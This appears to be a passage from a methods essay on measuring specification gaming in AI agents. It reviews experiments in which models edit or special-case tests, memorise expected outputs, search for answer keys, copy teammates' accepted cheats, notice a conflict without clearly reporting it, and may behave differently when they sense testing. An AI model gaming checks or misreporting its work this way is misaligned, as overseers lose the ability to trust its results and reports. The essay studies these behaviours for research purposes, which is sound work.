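With p = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 0.5 ± 0.098, or about 40 to 60 per cent. The formula gives an interval of zero width when no gaming is observed, but by an exact method, no gaming in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. The difference between two cells near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and a joint effect, which is a difference between two such differences, by about 20. The experiment would easily reveal that hiding the tests eliminates gaming on blocked tasks, but it could miss a moderate joint effect of training and exposure.

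The researcher should use 100 different tasks rather than run ten tasks ten times each, because repeated runs on one task mostly give information about that task. The researcher should again record failed attempts to cheat separately, along with each kind of honest behaviour. *The Troy Moment* (2026), for example, studies what makes an agent with an impossible task stop, escalate the problem, reinterpret the rule or keep going.

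### Training on scores

No published experiment found for this comparison has all eight cells, but several cover parts of the design. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer-service agent could avoid giving angry customers the link for rating it. In another, the model had to summarise a missing article and could make the summary up. They tested four pairs of openly available models. Each pair was a model and a version of it given further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The version with further training gamed more in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent.

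All the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems. On average, gaming rose by 301 per cent in the three coding settings but by 43 per cent in the other five. This suggests a joint effect, in which training on scores increases gaming more on tasks that resemble the training.

However, the three coding settings are also the three that the researchers describe as impossible to complete normally, so the larger increase could come from the blocked tasks. The overlap is only partial, since a sales agent in one of the other settings could not reach its quota honestly either. Relative increases can also mislead because they depend on the starting rate. A rise from 5 to 20 per cent of runs is an increase of 300 per cent, while a rise from 40 to 57 per cent is an increase of only about 43 per cent but adds more gamed runs. In the more complicated settings, some of the models without the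 extra training also did not get far enough to have a chance to cheat, which would keep their starting rates low.

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares a similar pair of models on tasks that agents could complete honestly. DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6 per cent of them, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which shares its architecture and initial training but then had reinforcement learning, gamed 13.9 per cent. The two differ in everything their developer did after the initial training, so Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. The comparison matches rows 101 and 100 of the truth table (an exposed grader and a solvable task, with and without training on scores), and the model trained on scores gamed more often, as expected. But 13.9 per cent is far below the 80 per cent cut-off, so the truth table would record neither row as leading to gaming.

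### Blocked tasks and access to the grader

ImpossibleBench comes closest to filling the empty rows. Zhong and colleagues gave agents impossible software tasks with full, read-only or no access to the tests. When the tests were hidden, the rate of successful cheating fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence for "G and B" over plain "B", at least for these tasks. It mostly concerns row 011, because several of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning. It also provides little information about failed attempts, because the researchers counted a run as cheating only if the agent passed the tests.

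Read-only access worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing the tests. It worked less well with models that used other methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and treated it differently. The codebook's question about the exposed grader covers both seeing and changing the tests, and this result is a good reason to split it into two. However, hiding the tests led the models to solve fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

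Restricting access also reduces gaming on solvable tasks, but by less. In Thaman's benchmark, removing files that the task did not require cut the average rate of gaming from 6.5 to 4.1 per cent. Thaman also tested three other measures separately: isolating the grader and protecting its files (3.8 per cent), checking each step of the work (4.4) and randomising intermediate outputs (5.2). All four together cut gaming to 0.8 per cent, with almost no loss of honest success. If each measure had removed the same proportion of gaming in combination as it did alone, the rate would have been about 1.3 per cent. The actual result is only slightly better than that, and Thaman did not test the measures in pairs.

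Zhao and colleagues left the tests visible and made them more thorough, also with mixed results. The gap between visible and hidden tests shrank from 35 points to 9 for a database program, but grew by 25 points for a compiler. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the method used to search for solutions chose a later program that had memorised the expected outputs and passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. The codebook records whether a model's training rewarded high scores, but not whether solutions were selected by score after training, as they were here.

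Making a task harder and making it impossible are different kinds of change. Thaman made solvable tasks harder without changing the ways to cheat, and all 13 models gamed more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 per cent, which could be chance, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on impossible tasks, where models cheated less if the original task had been hard. A plausible explanation is that extra difficulty makes an honest solution less attractive when one exists, but otherwise only makes the task harder to understand well enough to cheat.

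Experimenters can also change a model's internal activity, which nobody can do by comparing published reports. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, this pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. Moderately reducing it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, which suggests one way a blocked task could lead to gaming. But in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern did not distinguish runs with cheating from honest failures, so it can't be the whole explanation.

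### Instructions and permitted ways out

In June 2025, METR added various sentences to the instructions for a task that a model was gaming in 80 per cent of runs. Rogero reproduces the results. The rate was still 80 per cent with a sentence asking the model not to cheat, 70 per cent with one asking it not to reward hack, and 95 per cent with one asking it to use only methods the designer probably intended. These figures are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 runs for each sentence. If there were 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 80 per cent rate is about 56 to 94 per cent, and the comparison doesn't show that any of the sentences made a difference.

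Later experiments found much larger effects. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 impossible programming problems with four versions of the instructions, all of which forbade changing the tests. Both models cheated more than 85 per cent of the time with the two loosest versions. The strictest version told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and cheating fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3.

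Ozer and Nti had planned to test pressure, not clearer instructions. They tested three levels of pressure (none, repeated failure and a threat of shutdown), each with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every change. Neither the pressure nor the notice had an effect that survived correction for multiple tests. They added the sentence giving the instructions priority only after a colleague had reviewed the design. With that sentence, the five models that had cheated in 65 to 100 per cent of runs cheated in none, a fall too large to put down to chance.

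That sentence may have removed an ambiguity as well as forbidding something. The original instructions told agents to follow the written specification but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, so some of what the researchers counted as cheating could have been a defensible choice between conflicting instructions. Failing to report the conflict clearly is harder to defend. The three models that cheated in the planned experiment recognised it in their reasoning in 95 per cent of runs but clearly reported it in only 27 per cent.

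Agents may also cheat less if they have an approved alternative. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a human, cheating on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3. This option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. In the missing-article setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not do. This cut gaming to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, which was at 7 per cent. A similar option worked less well in their other two coding settings.

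Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested an approved alternative and a prohibition together. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests or faulty checking code. Some had a tool for reporting problems to a human, some had a written policy against reward hacking, some had both and some had neither. Each figure comes from 360 runs:

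| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The combination worked best, but its two parts do not seem to have strengthened each other. In Gomez's analysis, the tool alone divided the odds of gaming by 2.14 and the policy alone by 4.10. If the effects were independent, the two together would divide the odds by about 8.8, which is close to the observed 9.2. The results for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, seem to differ from this pattern, but the differences are small and could easily be due to chance. It gamed in 11 of 45 runs with neither measure, 13 with the tool, 14 with the policy and 8 with both, so its gaming rose with either measure alone and fell only with both.

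Two features of the design make the figures less certain. The instructions for the combined condition were worded slightly differently from those for its parts, as Gomez acknowledges. Gomez also dropped models that gamed less than 8 per cent of the screening runs, and seems to have used the same runs as the baseline, since the two sets of figures are identical. A model that reached the 8 per cent threshold partly by chance would probably game less in later runs anyway, which would slightly exaggerate the improvement. This is a small version of the problem with choosing cases by their outcome.

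These results suggest that the codebook should also separate "explicit prohibition" from "approved alternative", because an instruction can forbid an exploit without giving the agent anything else to do.

### Which conditions the studies varied together

A study that changes one condition at a time can show that each matters, but not whether they work jointly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a clearer example of testing conditions together. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, who worked on programming problems with one faulty test. Many could see a record of their teammates' work. Four per cent cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

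In one of the experiments, Vaid varied both the label on the cheat and whether an honest agent warned the others about the faulty test. Warnings seem to work less well once the system has accepted a cheat. They cut the odds of cheating to about a seventh after an acceptance, compared with about a twenty-fifth overall. Among warned agents, 20 per cent cheated if the earlier cheat had no label and 82 per cent if the record marked it as accepted. These two percentages do not prove a joint effect, because acceptance encourages cheating with or without a warning.

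The table below leaves out the choice of model, which all these studies varied.

| Study | Varied separately | Varied together |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Instructions, repeated submissions, option to stop | Access to tests and blocked tasks, but with cheating rates only for blocked tasks |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Four restrictions, difficulty | All four restrictions at once, but no pairs |
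| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning effort, two added instructions | Training and setting |
| Zhao and colleagues | Coverage of the visible tests | Coding agent and search method |
| Ozer and Nti | Sentence giving the instructions priority | Pressure and notice of an auditor |
| Gomez | Brief instruction without a policy or tool | Policy and reporting tool |
| Vaid | Number of accepted cheats in view | Acceptance and warnings |

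None of the experiments combined exposure, blocked tasks and training. Zhong and colleagues could have come close, because they ran both solvable and impossible tasks at each level of access. But they measured cheating only on the impossible tasks, where passing the tests proves that the model cheated. To detect cheating on the solvable tasks, someone would have had to read the transcripts.

### When an agent games three runs in ten

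Suppose an agent games the specification in 30 of 100 runs under the same conditions. Those conditions are not sufficient for gaming, since the agent behaved honestly in the other 70 runs. But "not sufficient" also describes conditions under which the agent never games. If the agent games in 1 per cent of runs without the original conditions, they clearly matter.

A rate of 30 per cent can also have two causes. The agent may game each task in about three runs out of ten, or it may always game three tasks out of ten and never the others. In the first case, runs differ because the model produces its output partly at random, and comparing tasks will not explain the differences. In the second, the tasks must differ in some way the researcher has not recorded, and comparing them as cases might reveal it.

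Real results look more like the second. In Gomez's baseline runs, the rate of gaming was 2.5 per cent on one problem and 77.5 per cent on another. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9 per cent of another. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

One solution is to treat each pairing of a model and a task as a case, and to count it as positive if the rate of gaming is above a threshold, such as 20 per cent. The researcher needs enough runs to tell which side of the threshold a case is on. If three runs out of ten are gamed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. With 30 out of 100, it narrows to about 21 to 40 per cent. If the interval includes the threshold, the researcher can repeat the analysis with the case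 coded each way. The threshold should depend on the purpose of the study. For a company whose agents do a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent is a thousand gamed tasks a day, but a threshold of 20 per cent would code that case as negative.

The alternative is to model the rates directly, as Gomez does with a form of logistic regression:

log odds of gaming = baseline + effect of condition + effect of model + effect of task

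The last two terms allow some models and tasks to have higher rates than others. Gomez estimates that the effects of tasks have a standard deviation of 1.07. Conditions that produce a rate of 30 per cent on a typical task would then produce about 56 per cent on a task one standard deviation above it and 13 per cent on a task one standard deviation below. Gomez calculates that, because of this variation, 360 runs on nine problems provide only as much information as about 27 independent runs for some comparisons.

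Modelling the rates keeps the difference between 1 and 19 per cent, but it needs the full counts. Thresholds are more useful for comparing experiments with published reports, but a report often shows only that gaming happened at least once, which depends partly on how often people ran the system. An agent with a 1 per cent rate has a 63 per cent chance of gaming at least once in 100 independent runs, and is almost certain to do so in 1,000. A widely used system could therefore produce more reports of gaming than a rarely used one with a much higher rate.

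### What experiments can miss

The artificial tasks may have faults that their designers did not intend. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses ImpossibleBench, leaves out 54 of the 348 software tasks in one version and 66 in the other because the altered test files were broken. Some of them would not compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that neither the correct repair nor an empty one passed the altered tests, but both also fail when the test file doesn't run, so the check would not catch such a file. Since a model can hardly pass tests that don't run, these tasks probably made cheating look rarer than it was.

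Models may also behave differently when they notice that they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. But a model may notice without mentioning it, and the researchers could read only part of the reasoning for most of the leading models. They cite work by Anthropic in which suppressing such remarks made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some tests. If the same is true of specification gaming, a low rate in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary use.

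An experiment also cannot show the effect of a condition that it holds constant, and a single sentence in the instructions can be such a condition. Vaid noticed that agents starting with an empty team record cheated more than agents working alone, and traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it. Ozer and Nti's instructions contained a similar statement in every run, so the high rates of cheating they found may depend on it. The codebook has no question about such statements either.

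Most of the other experiments tested agents working alone, so they could not have found that agents copy each other's cheats. This copying depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

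### What case comparison can still contribute

Reports can help researchers decide which experiments to run. The eight-cell design needs 800 runs, but testing all six conditions in the codebook would take 64 cells and 6,400 runs. Ozer and Nti spent $20.56 on 240 runs of very short tasks, so 800 such runs would cost about $70. Thaman's longer tasks cost $5 to $50 per run, so 6,400 runs would cost $32,000 to $320,000. A researcher with a small budget could use the truth table to choose a few cells, starting with rows that have mixed results and empty rows that separate one solution from another.

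Because long runs are expensive, experimenters will also tend to study short tasks, while some of the most serious incidents took place over days. Nobody should recreate the attack on Hugging Face as an experiment. Reports are also the only evidence on how often the conditions occur together in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and recommends research into how often a first cheat arises in groups of agents that companies actually use. A finding that accepted cheats spread matters much more if cheats are often accepted.

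Case comparison can also show where an experimental result stops applying. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating in ImpossibleBench, but an agent can still game a hidden grader if it finds the answers elsewhere. Rogero describes incidents in which agents went looking for answers that nobody had given them. During one test with internet access, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and searched for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. A researcher might have coded the tests in both settings as hidden, although only the second gave agents internet access. After comparing them, the researcher could add internet access to the codebook, recode the earlier cases and then vary it in the next experiment, using a simulated internet to avoid putting real websites at risk.
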